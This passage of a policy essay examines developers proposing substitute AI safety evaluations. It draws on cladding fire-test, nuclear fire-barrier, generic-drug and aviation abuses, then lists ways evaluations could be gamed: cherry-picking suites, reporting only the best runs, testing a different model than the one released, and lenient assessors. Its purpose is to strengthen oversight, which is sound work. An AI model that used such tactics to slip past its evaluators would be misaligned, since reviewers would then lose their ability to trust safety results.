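Tesla has now taken the route that Zoox abandoned. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with self-certified Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The agency opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved. As with Zoox, the agency is examining how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply.

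NHTSA then ordered Tesla to justify the certification under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply contains no information. Regulators are also hurrying to rewrite the standards (Axios, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*). If they finish before the investigation ends, Tesla may never have to prove that it complied with the old ones.

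Self-certification would work worse for AI evaluations than it has for robotaxis. Outsiders can see from a photograph that a vehicle has no brake pedal, but they can't easily tell a weak test suite from a strong one. A developer could also release several models in the two and a half years that NHTSA took to report on Zoox.

### How sure the reviewer should be

A simple calculation connects the standard of proof to the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the alternative is equivalent. If the reviewer accepts it, the chance of a false acceptance is 1 − *p*, and that mistake costs C_FA. If the reviewer rejects it, the chance of a false rejection is *p*, and that mistake costs C_FR. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

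(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_FR

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

| Cost of a false acceptance | Accept only if the probability of equivalence exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal to a false rejection | 50% |
| 3 times a false rejection | 75% |
| 9 times a false rejection | 90% |
| 99 times a false rejection | 99% |

The workplace standard of "more likely than not" therefore makes sense when the two mistakes are equally bad, but for AI they usually aren't. After a false rejection, the developer of the overnight suite has to pay for 20 days of expert testing and delay the release of its model by a few weeks. It can still run the suite, so the public doesn't lose whatever the suite would have found. After a false acceptance, a dangerous model may go out with weak safeguards. For a new model that might help with biological weapons, 90% looks like the minimum threshold. For a small update to a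 model that the developer can withdraw at any time, a threshold closer to 75% could be reasonable.

The reviewer can't get *p* from a statistical test alone. Passing a test with a 5% error rate doesn't make equivalence 95% probable, because the probability also depends on how many of the submitted suites are equivalent. Suppose equivalent suites pass 80% of the time and others pass 5% of the time. If half of all submitted suites are equivalent, a suite that passes has a 94% chance of being equivalent (0.40 out of 0.425). If only one in five is, the chance is 80% (0.16 out of 0.20). With a 90% threshold, the reviewer should accept the suite in the first case but not in the second, even if the trial results are identical.

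### What the threshold leaves out

The formula allows only acceptance and rejection, but a reviewer can also ask for more evidence. Suppose a false rejection causes a loss of 1 unit and a false acceptance a loss of 9, and the reviewer thinks the suite is 80% likely to be equivalent. Accepting it has an expected loss of 1.8 (0.2 × 9), and rejecting it 0.8. Suppose also that a further trial would pass 95% of equivalent suites and 10% of inferior ones. If the reviewer follows its result, the expected loss from mistakes falls from 0.8 to 0.22 (0.04 from false rejections and 0.18 from false acceptances). The trial is worth running unless its expense and delay add up to more than 0.58 units.

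The calculation also treats every inferior suite as equally bad. A suite that falls just short of the margin does much less damage than one that fails to detect any dangerous model, so a reviewer who is 85% sure should also ask how bad the other 15% could be. Wrongly accepting a suite and wrongly rejecting one also harm different people, and only the developer is likely to complain. If the threshold isn't fixed in advance, a reviewer under pressure will probably become more inclined to accept.

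The same arithmetic applies when a reviewer misses the deadline for deciding a claim. Suppose six of every ten claims are sound, and refusing a sound claim again does 1 unit of harm while approving an unsound one does 9. Refusing ten unread claims then does 6 units of harm, and approving all ten does 36. Automatic approval is the less harmful default only when more than nine claims in ten are sound.

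### Why developers should carry the burden

The developer should have to prove equivalence because it has evidence that the reviewer can get only by asking. It knows how many versions of the suite it discarded, whether the model trained on similar tasks, and which runs it left out of the report. If the reviewer had to prove that a suite was inferior, a developer would gain by keeping poor records. The developer also creates the uncertainty, since it could have used the prescribed evaluation. Under the European Commission's suggested gap analysis, the developer already makes the comparison.

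Some researchers would go further and make developers prove that the model itself is safe. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want them to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts this with the view of Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Righetti therefore wants tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon.

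Miotti and Wasil partly concede the objection that nobody can prove the absence of danger. They say developers would ideally show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they acknowledge that this isn't possible in practice and suggest that broader risk assessments may have to suffice. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

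This is a good objection to making developers prove that a model is safe, but it is a poor reason not to make them prove equivalence. The developer of the overnight suite only has to show that the suite finds about as much as the experts do, not that its model is harmless, and reference cases can test that. The objection becomes a good one again if the reviewer demands proof that the suite would catch every unexpected problem, because the experts couldn't prove that about their own testing either.

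Another complaint is that a heavy burden of proof delays better methods. This objection is usually weak for AI, because a developer can use its new method alongside the prescribed one while it waits. It is much stronger when the prescribed evaluation is out of date or doesn't suit the model, since the developer must spend 20 days of scarce expert time on results that nobody should rely on. A false rejection then does more harm, so the threshold should be lower. The reviewer could also allow the substitute for a limited time, as interim orders do in workplace law, but only for models that the developer can still withdraw.

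Small firms may be unable to afford to prove equivalence. Putting 40 model versions through 20 days of expert testing each would take 800 working days. Today this matters little for most developers, because the heaviest duties fall mainly on large companies, and a small one can still use the prescribed evaluation. It matters more for an independent company that designs a better test but has no models to try it on. A public body could lend such a company reference models and share the cost of the trial, but the reviewer would still reject the test if the results were inconclusive.

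The burden of proof should shift to the reviewer where the reviewer holds the evidence. A developer can't know how often the experts missed something in a competitor's model, but a reviewer that receives every developer's results may be able to calculate this. The reviewer should publish the experts' detection rate, or at least give it to applicants. If nobody has measured that rate, the reviewer can't fairly reject a suite for failing to match it, and should set a minimum detection rate for the suite instead.

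## How equivalence claims have been abused

A developer that has to prove equivalence also decides which evidence the reviewer sees. Even a well-designed trial can't expose a poor substitute if the developer misreports the results. In cladding, nuclear fire protection and generic medicines, companies hid facts that would have defeated their claims. A claim can be disputed without being an abuse. Zoox, for example, argued openly that some vehicle standards didn't apply to its robotaxi, and the regulator could respond.

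### Fire tests before the Grenfell Tower fire

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread so fast mainly because the building's outer panels had cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The combustible insulation behind the panels also contributed.

English guidance offered two ways to show that the outer wall of a building over 18 metres tall was safe. A builder could use insulation "of limited combustibility", or could show that the whole wall, including its frame, insulation, fire barriers and panels, had passed a full-scale fire test called BS 8414. A pass applied only to the exact wall tested. Because builders could not test every possible wall, the industry also used *desktop studies*, officially called *assessments in lieu of test*, in which a specialist argued that an untested wall would pass because similar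 walls had. These studies are a kind of equivalence claim.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes what two insulation manufacturers did with this system. Kingspan made K15, a combustible foam board. In May 2005 a wall passed the full-scale test with K15 behind cement-based boards that nobody would use as cladding on a real building. Kingspan hoped that BRE, the laboratory that ran the test, would write a report extending the result to other walls, but BRE didn't. Kingspan still told customers that K15 was suitable for tall buildings.

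In 2006 Kingspan changed the chemistry of the foam and perforated its foil facing. The new version caught fire faster and gave off about twice as much heat in small-scale tests. Four walls containing it failed the full-scale test in 2007 and 2008, and a Kingspan employee described the first of these tests as a "raging inferno". The company kept selling the new board based on the 2005 test of the old one, and withdrew that test report only in October 2020.

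Kingspan began testing again in 2014. A wall failed in January, and another failed in March even though it contained a trial version of K15 that wasn't on sale. BRE still issued a test report for the March wall. According to Inside Housing's *Kingspan used BRE report on failed test as basis for 29 desktop studies*, none of the 29 studies mentioned that the wall had failed. In July a wall with a different trial version passed, and Kingspan used that result to sell ordinary K15.

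Celotex, a competitor, was losing sales because it had no insulation for tall buildings. Its first test wall failed in February 2014, when flames rose over the top after 26 minutes. For the second, Celotex used thicker cladding and put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards near the temperature sensors that decided the result. It covered these boards with thinner cladding to keep the surface as continuous as possible. The wall passed in May, and Celotex marketed the insulation without mentioning the boards. BRE's report did not list them among the components, although one of its photographs showed them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the BRE employee in charge of the test had known about the boards, which he denied.

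Designers and building inspectors relied on the manufacturers' literature and on certificates from bodies that had not examined the test evidence properly. Most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower came from Celotex. About 5% was Kingspan's K15, which Kingspan did not know had been used there.

In 2013, a Celotex employee, Jonathan Roper, worked out that Kingspan was profiting from customers' ignorance of the rules. He told his manager that doing the right thing would require "a complete re-education of the market". Celotex copied Kingspan instead. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts one developer's weak AI evaluation may pressure competitors to use one like it.

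The UK government then banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals and care homes over 18 metres tall, with effect from 21 December 2018, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Government Response to the Consultation on Amendments to Statutory Guidance on Assessments* (2018). An assessment can no longer replace a cladding test on these buildings. For other cases, the ministry proposed that assessors follow a published standard for extending test results, or general principles where no standard exists, and include details of the tests they relied on. The government's *Circular letter Approved Document B Dec 2018* (2018) announced amended guidance restricting assessments, which came into force on 21 January 2019.

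The ministry asked about restricting assessments, and 159 of the 188 people and organisations that answered were in favour. But only half of those who answered supported the proposed wording on who should be allowed to write an assessment, and many critics said it did not define competence clearly.

### Thermo-Lag in nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have to protect the cables of essential safety equipment from fire, in some places with a barrier that resists it for one or three hours. In the early 1980s, the company Thermal Science began selling plants a barrier material called Thermo-Lag and told them that an independent laboratory, Industrial Testing Laboratories, had tested it.

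According to NRC's *EA-95-009* (1999), Thermal Science wrote the laboratory's reports itself, on the laboratory's stationery. The laboratory's representative only watched the fire tests and checked the furnace temperature. Thermal Science also added copied signatures to some reports, and told witnesses to backdate worksheets so that they appeared to have watched the construction of the test pieces. It built most of these pieces without following its own manual for plants installing the barrier.

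Plants then installed variations of their own. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-79* reported that the agency couldn't verify that independent tests or engineering analyses covered all of them. Plants had begun reporting problems in 1989, and in December 1991 NRC inspectors discovered who had written the laboratory's reports.

Later tests at Sandia, a US government laboratory, showed why the construction of a test piece matters. *An evaluation of the fire barrier system thermo-lag 330-1*, by Nowlen, describes tests of two three-hour barriers built to the manufacturer's instructions and an exact copy of one of the manufacturer's original test pieces. All three failed early, but the copy, which had reinforcements that plants didn't normally use, lasted longest.

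A jury acquitted Thermal Science and its president of criminal charges in 1995. The NRC still imposed a $900,000 civil penalty in 1999 for nine sets of inaccurate or incomplete statements. The company denied making them deliberately.

In 1994 the NRC issued more detailed criteria for testing these barriers, and in 1998 it ordered plants to bring their Thermo-Lag into compliance. NIRS's *Fire Protection* alleges that some plants used unapproved "manual actions", in which staff operate equipment by hand, instead of repairing the barriers. NIRS campaigns against nuclear power, so its allegation needs checking. Still, one failed equivalence claim can lead to another.

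### Generic medicines

The maker of a generic medicine doesn't have to repeat the original drug's clinical trials. It usually shows *bioequivalence* instead, meaning its version delivers about the same amount of the drug into volunteers' blood at about the same speed. Patients and doctors can't check this, so they depend on the company's data.

Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at the Indian generics manufacturer Ranbaxy, told US authorities that the company had fabricated data for many of its products, including bioequivalence data. Ranbaxy sold generics around the world. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling substandard drugs and making false statements to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the company agreed to pay $500 million. The false statements concerned *stability tests*, which check whether a medicine keeps its strength in storage. Ranbaxy had run some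 of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported. The plea is therefore firm evidence that Ranbaxy falsified safety data, but not that it falsified bioequivalence studies.

A more recent case involves Synapse Labs, a research company in Pune, India, that ran bioequivalence studies for many manufacturers. European inspectors found irregularities in its study data and problems with its records and computer systems. In March 2024 the European Medicines Agency confirmed its advice to suspend most of the several hundred medicines that depended on Synapse's studies. In June the FDA told manufacturers to repeat their Synapse studies elsewhere. The regulators didn't have to prove each study false, because they could no longer rely on any of them. If many AI developers used the same outside evaluator, a similar discovery could undermine all their equivalence claims at once.

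The most useful US rule changes came before either case. In 1989 the American company Vitarine admitted passing off a brand-name drug as its own generic in a bioequivalence test. The FDA later required laboratories to keep samples of the drugs they test so that inspectors can check them. Since 2009 it has also required companies to submit every bioequivalence study of the product they want to sell, including failed ones. Previously a company could run several studies and submit only the one that passed.

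### Picking a method after seeing the results

Suppose a developer has ten inadequate test suites, each with a 5% chance of passing a comparison with the experts by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

| Methods tried | Chance that at least one inadequate method passes | Pass rate per method that would keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
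| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |

Suites from one developer would probably share some questions and run on the same models, so the true figure for ten suites would be between 5% and 40%. The reviewer can apply a stricter pass mark, as in the last column, but only if they know how many methods the developer tried.

Hidden attempts also make a pass less informative. In the previous section's example, where half of the submitted suites were equivalent, a suite that passed was 94% likely to be equivalent. If each developer without an equivalent suite secretly tries ten suites, 40% of those developers will have a pass to submit, and the likelihood that a passing suite is equivalent drops to 67% (0.40/0.60 instead of 0.40/0.425). The reviewer would see the same trial report in both cases.

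A developer can get a similar benefit by repeating one test and reporting the best result. Celotex did this when measuring how well its insulation kept heat in. The standard required at least one measurement every 24 hours. From at least 2009, the company took several a day and recorded the best one. If a suite's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of five runs will on average be about 3.5 points below the true value, which is most of a 4-point equivalence margin.

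Something similar has happened in AI, though not in a safety evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The study found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If a company tests many versions and publishes only its best result, its models will look better than they are. This kind of selection is a plausible risk in safety evaluations, but it has not yet been documented there.

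Developers may also leave themselves room to choose the pass mark after seeing the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' published safety plans against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The plans often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them.

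The standard countermeasure is for the developer to register the exact version of the suite, the number of runs, the cut-off and the margin with the reviewer before the trial. The best-known evidence for registration comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large US trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, only two did. Other changes in research may explain part of the difference.

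Registration doesn't stop a developer from trying ten suites in private and registering one that passes. The reviewer can deal with this by testing the registered suite on new reference cases. An inadequate suite that passed the first time by luck has a 5% chance of passing again, so the developer's overall chance of getting an inadequate suite accepted falls from 40% to 2%. This works only if the developer can't keep submitting new suites without limit.

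If repeats are necessary, a rule can set how to count the results. In 2004 Arconic, the maker of Grenfell's outer panels, used a European fire test that starts by averaging the results from three specimens. If that average misses the required standard, the laboratory may test two more specimens. It must then discard the highest and lowest of the five results and average the rest, so the manufacturer can't keep only the best ones.

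Secret test questions also help, but probably not in every case. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. When the simulated benchmarks kept their questions and scoring weights secret, most of their scores became better indicators of customer satisfaction, but a few became worse. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so this result is a reason to check secret benchmarks rather than reject them.

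### Testing something other than the product

A true test result can support a false claim, as happened with Kingspan's K15 insulation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry describes eight full-scale tests from 2005 to July 2014. Two met the criteria, but neither used the version of K15 that Kingspan sold after 2006. In July 2014 a Kingspan employee had labels reading "trial" removed from the boards before they reached the laboratory, and BRE's reports called the boards simply K15.

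AI developers can change a model much more easily than Kingspan could change a foam. A developer might test a version that refuses more requests than the one it releases, or remove a tool during the test and restore it afterwards. The tested and released models could also differ without any intent to deceive, if the developer continues training after the evaluators have finished.

In a documented case from 2025, again on Chatbot Arena, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The different model that people could download ranked far lower when the site tested it. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but the site's operators said it should have made the difference clearer. This ranking too measured popularity, and a similar switch in a safety evaluation remains a plausible risk.

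A *cryptographic hash* is better than a label for checking a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The evaluator can record the hash of the model it tested, and an inspector can compare it with the hash of the model on the developer's servers. This reliably detects a changed file, but not a change in the instructions, tools or safety filters around the model, so the reviewer needs a record of those as well.

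Keeping a copy of the tested model, as is done with the FDA's drug samples, would be even more useful. If the released model later did something dangerous, investigators could check whether the tested model would have done it too.

### Stretching a result

Desktop studies can be honest. Several industry respondents to the consultation by the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government said that assessments had worked safely for years on products such as fire doors. One building inspector sensibly accepted an assessment for a change of colour but not for a change of a main component. The ministry said that an assessment should extrapolate or interpolate from relevant test data and should not be "an estimate".

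Kingspan extrapolated from a single test result in several ways at once. The wall tested in 2005 had a masonry backing, old K15 and unusual cladding, but the company used the result for steel frames, new K15 and ordinary cladding. Extrapolation can also happen in small steps, as when manufacturers compare each new medical device with the one before.

An AI developer might show that its suite matches the experts on chatbots that answer in English, then use it for agents that control a computer in any language. The change in the type of system or the change in language could make the suite fail. This risk is plausible and serious because new models often differ from old ones in several ways at once.

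The reviewer can limit extrapolation by approving the suite for a stated range of models, languages, tools and hazards, and requiring new evidence outside that range. England's rules now combine a ban where the danger is greatest with conditions elsewhere. The ban stops both good and bad desktop studies for the buildings it covers. It also makes the full-scale test more important, although Celotex had shown that this test could be manipulated too.

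### Leaving out the failures

Kingspan had a contractual duty to tell its certifier, the British Board of Agrément, about changes to K15 and new information about its suitability. It never mentioned the new formula or the four failures. When the Board proposed clarifying that the 2005 test covered only one particular wall, a Kingspan manager told colleagues to "let the file gather dust". The duty to disclose had little effect because nobody checked whether Kingspan complied.

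In December 2004, Arconic had its panels tested in two forms, one fixed with rivets and one folded into *cassettes*, which hang on hidden rails and were the form used on Grenfell Tower. The certifier learned of the cassette test only in November 2018, from an expert's report to the inquiry, and suspended the panels' certificate for non-disclosure.

Thermal Science reported test results selectively to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A barrier around a cable traps heat, so the cable can safely carry less current. The company gave the NRC measurements of this effect and called them the most conservative it had. According to the NRC, it knew of a newer test with less favourable results.

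An AI developer could likewise submit 12 comparisons with the experts and leave out the three in which its suite missed a dangerous skill. So far, the documented problem is more with companies' promises than with their test results. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in safety plans appeared to have become weaker without clear justification. When a company publishes no log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has weakened a promise or learned something new.

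The obvious remedy is to make developers disclose all runs, and the FDA's 2009 rule is a good model because it requires applicants to include failed studies. A reviewer of AI evaluations could require a numbered log of every run on the suite, including abandoned ones, with the raw transcripts. A developer could still omit runs, but it would have to lie to do so, and checking the log against its computing records might reveal the missing runs.

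Raw evidence also makes a lie harder to maintain. Celotex asked BRE to take the photograph showing the extra boards out of the test report, and BRE left it in. But evidence helps only if someone examines it. Two BRE colleagues checked the report before publication and didn't ask about the white layer in the photograph.

### Choosing a lenient assessor

In 2009 Kingspan obtained a certificate for K15 from LABC, which represents local authorities' building inspectors. LABC gave the assessment to an inspector in Herefordshire, where Kingspan made K15. He had no training in fire testing, and the county had no buildings over 18 metres tall. LABC told him he could take the British Board of Agrément's certificate at face value, but that certificate repeated claims from Kingspan's marketing. The new certificate wrongly stated that K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility. It helped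 Kingspan so much that the company stopped its full-scale testing of K15.

BRE had more expertise but had grown too close to its customers. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that BRE had sacrificed rigour and independence for the sake of its finances. A laboratory's presence at a test is therefore a weak safeguard if the manufacturer is the laboratory's customer.

A witness also has to see how the test was prepared. When the NRC challenged Thermal Science's early reports, the company moved its testing to another laboratory and said that the new laboratory had "total control". But the NRC found that Thermal Science was still building the test pieces and deciding where the temperature sensors went. Someone who watched the overnight suite run might similarly miss that the developer had already trained the model on the questions.

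In AI, the conflict of interest is documented, but its effect on safety results isn't. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may depend on payment from the developers they assess, or sell them other services. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict. Internal checks also appear limited in the companies' published safety plans. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 plans a score of zero for involving internal auditors, though a company may do more than it publishes.

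A reviewer could choose the evaluator and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. Evidence for this approach from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat is unusually good. Each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown.

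Repeated tests can also reveal that a product was never good enough. Nuclear plants began using another fire barrier, Hemyc, in the 1980s. About two decades later, in 2005, it failed to give the expected one hour of protection in tests that the NRC sponsored, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. For AI, a reviewer would have to repeat a sample of tests sooner, before release or at least before the developer replaces the model.

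### Penalties for false statements

Thermal Science's case shows why a reviewer shouldn't rely on criminal prosecution. After the acquittal, the NRC could still impose a civil penalty under a 1991 rule that covers suppliers as well as plant operators. But all nine violations concerned what Thermal Science told the NRC in 1991 and 1992, when plants had already been buying the barrier for about a decade.

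A company's staff can also avoid questioning if they live abroad. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry wanted to question four Arconic witnesses who lived in France and Germany, but could not compel them to attend. Three refused, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign proceedings. The inquiry still reached firm conclusions because the police had obtained the company's documents. Reviewers should make access to a foreign AI developer's records a condition of accepting its evaluation, rather than wait for an investigation to obtain them.

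The size of the penalty matters too. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own safety plans, although what counts as a violation is unclear. That maximum is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer to which the law's main duties apply. Suppose a false claim saves a developer $5 million and has a one in ten chance of discovery. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover could reach that level for a large company.

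When false claims are more likely to be discovered, a smaller fine is enough to deter them, and employees are often the first to know about them. Thakur received about $48 million from the Ranbaxy settlement under a US law that rewards people who report fraud against the government. At Kingspan, the employee who called the 2007 test a raging inferno warned his managers repeatedly, but he also helped write the company's misleading letters to customers. An AI developer's staff would need a safe way to reach the reviewer directly, since the managers who receive an internal warning may have approved the claim themselves.

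## What reviewers need in staff, skill and access

Most safeguards against abuse give the reviewer more work. The reviewer has to read the log of every run, prepare the secret reference cases and find out why any comparisons are missing. An authority with too few staff will skip some of this work, and bad claims will pass because nobody had time to find the flaws.

### Why equivalence claims take longer to review

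If the developer in the invented example uses the prescribed evaluation, the reviewer's job is fairly simple. The reviewer checks that the experts were qualified and independent and had 20 working days and enough access, then checks which safeguards their score requires.

If the developer submits its overnight suite instead of the prescribed expert test, the reviewer must first decide what the expert test was for. It then needs to know how often the experts miss something, which perhaps nobody has measured. It can only then study the suite, judge whether the comparison was fair, and decide which kinds of model the result covers. Few people have all the skills this takes, so the reviewer may need a specialist in the hazard, an engineer who can run the suite, and a statistician.

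Reading the suite's questions isn't enough either. OpenAI points out that a model's performance also depends on the *harness*, the software that controls how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from errors. Two suites with identical tasks can therefore give the same model different scores if their harnesses differ. To tell whether the model or the harness caused a low score, the reviewer needs access to both and enough computing power to rerun the tests.

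### An audit of hazardous-materials permits

The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) grants companies *special permits* to transport dangerous goods in ways that depart from its rules. The company must be fit to do the work, and its method must be at least as safe as the one in the rules. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *New Approaches Needed in Managing PHMSA’s Special Permits and Approvals Program* (2010) examined how well PHMSA checked both requirements, using a statistical sample of applications from January 2004 to August 2008.

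For nearly 65% of the 99 non-emergency permits in the sample, PHMSA's evaluation was incomplete, lacked evidence of equal safety, or did not exist. The auditors also looked at emergency permits and *approvals* (written consents for activities that need PHMSA's permission).

| Type of permission | Files examined | Files without an adequate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| New permits | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Renewals | 38 | 37 (97%) |
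| Joining another company's permit | 21 | 19 (90%) |
| Emergency permits | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Approvals | 56 | 56 (100%) |

The 65% depends heavily on the mix of files. PHMSA did much better on new permits than on renewals, where it relied on evaluations from years earlier. Officials said some of the old evaluations were lost when the office moved to a new computer system, but PHMSA renewed the permits without doing new ones. A reviewer of AI developers' claims could easily make the same mistake by relying on its evaluation of a test suite it accepted two models ago.

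A permit with a missing evaluation could still have been safe, and PHMSA said that permit holders had complied with the rules better than other companies over the previous ten years. But when the auditors visited 27 high-risk companies, all 16 that held special permits were breaking some of their permits' terms. PHMSA had also ignored applicants' safety records. In 2004, it gave a permit to a company that had had 321 earlier incidents.

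PHMSA accepted nine of the auditors' ten recommendations and part of the tenth. It introduced a form for recording why a permit would be as safe as following the rules, and began checking applicants' safety records. It was handling about 3,000 permit applications a year, and the Department of Transportation reported about 350 pending, or around six weeks' worth. A short queue is poor evidence that an agency has enough staff, because the agency can keep it short by skipping evaluations.

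### When managers overrule specialists

Specialists don't help if the people in charge disregard them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes two disputes in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

One case concerned the cable that moves the 737 MAX's rudder. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut the controls, as happened on a DC-10 that crashed in Iowa in 1989, killing 112 people. FAA rules therefore require designers to minimise this hazard. The FAA accepted the cable on an earlier 737 in 1997, but warned Boeing that the design would need another look if the engines changed, as they did on the MAX. In 2016 the FAA offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design, but at least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree to it.

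The agency set up an oversight board, which convened a panel of four more engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel found that the proposed method did not provide the minimum level of safety, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the certification had followed all rules, orders and procedures, and closed the matter. The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise.

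The other dispute was about lightning protection on the Boeing 787. More than half of the plane is carbon-fibre composite, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to keep lightning from igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018 Boeing decided the foil was unnecessary, and it built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

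Boeing said publicly that the 787 had other layers of protection against lightning and that the FAA had reviewed and approved the change. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, but need approval before they deliver it. Boeing delivered none of the altered aircraft before the FAA approved the change. But one FAA official thought Boeing had built the wings early to put pressure on the agency, since a refusal would cost Boeing millions of dollars. A reviewer is in a similar position when an AI developer has already trained a model and announced its release date.

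The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its account of the rudder dispute relies partly on a former FAA engineer who had sat on the oversight board. Neither the cable nor the foil caused the two MAX crashes. Managers may be right to overrule specialists, who can ask for more safety than a rule requires. The committee accepted that managers have the power to do this but objected that they had overruled so many experts without a substantive and persuasive answer to their concerns. A reviewer of AI developers' claims could avoid this by requiring its managers to answer each technical objection in writing and by publishing the answers with the decision.

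The 2020 law that set milestones for certification disputes also required the FAA to create a confidential channel for its engineers to report safety concerns. The channel helps when a manager doesn't listen, but the manager can still make the final decision.

### The staff of AI authorities

The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had 36 people when the Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the European Commission to increase this to 160 by 2030, as AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports. AI Founders expects the Office to act mostly on complaints until then. That would work badly for substitute evaluations, because hardly anyone outside the company is in a position to complain about a test that is too lenient.

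The American centre is in a worse state. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the former Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others expect the change to bring it more influence and perhaps more money than the $10 million a year it receives.

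That is about one-eighth of what its UK counterpart, AISI, receives, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before release, sometimes with their safeguards turned off, but it needs developers to agree to this access and may get only a few days. The AI Office can demand access by law but has far fewer people to use it.

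### How long the queue could get

A rough calculation shows what 36 people could do. Nobody has published the number of equivalence claims or the time each takes, so the inputs here are assumptions:

- Twelve developers each submit five claims a year, making 60.
- The unit spends a third of its time on these claims, which is equivalent to 12 full-time staff.
- Each person works 44 weeks a year, so the unit has 528 expert-weeks available.

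If each claim takes *w* expert-weeks, the unit can finish 528/*w* claims a year. The rest wait.

| Expert-weeks per claim | Claims finished in a year | Unfinished after one year | Wait for a claim that arrives then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 (room for 66) | 0 | Little, on average |
| 12 | 44 | 16 | 19 weeks |
| 20 | 26 | 34 | 66 weeks |

Twelve expert-weeks is three people for four weeks, which seems modest for a new method. Even at that figure, the wait grows by about 19 weeks every year, and a developer might replace its model before the unit starts reviewing the claim. The result depends most on *w*, which is also the number we know least about. The AI Office could quickly improve the estimate of *w* by recording the hours it spends on its first few cases.

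With 160 people and the same share of their time, the unit would have about 2,350 expert-weeks. That is enough for 60 claims, even at 20 weeks each. But the number of claims could easily double by 2030, and 120 claims at 20 weeks each would take slightly more expert-weeks than the unit would have.

The total also does not show shortages of particular skills. Suppose that four of the 36 people know enough about biological weapons to review claims in this area, and that each claim takes four person-weeks of their time. If they spent a third of their working year on these claims, they could handle about 15 a year, however many engineers the unit hired.

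### Fees, shared reviews and sorting by risk

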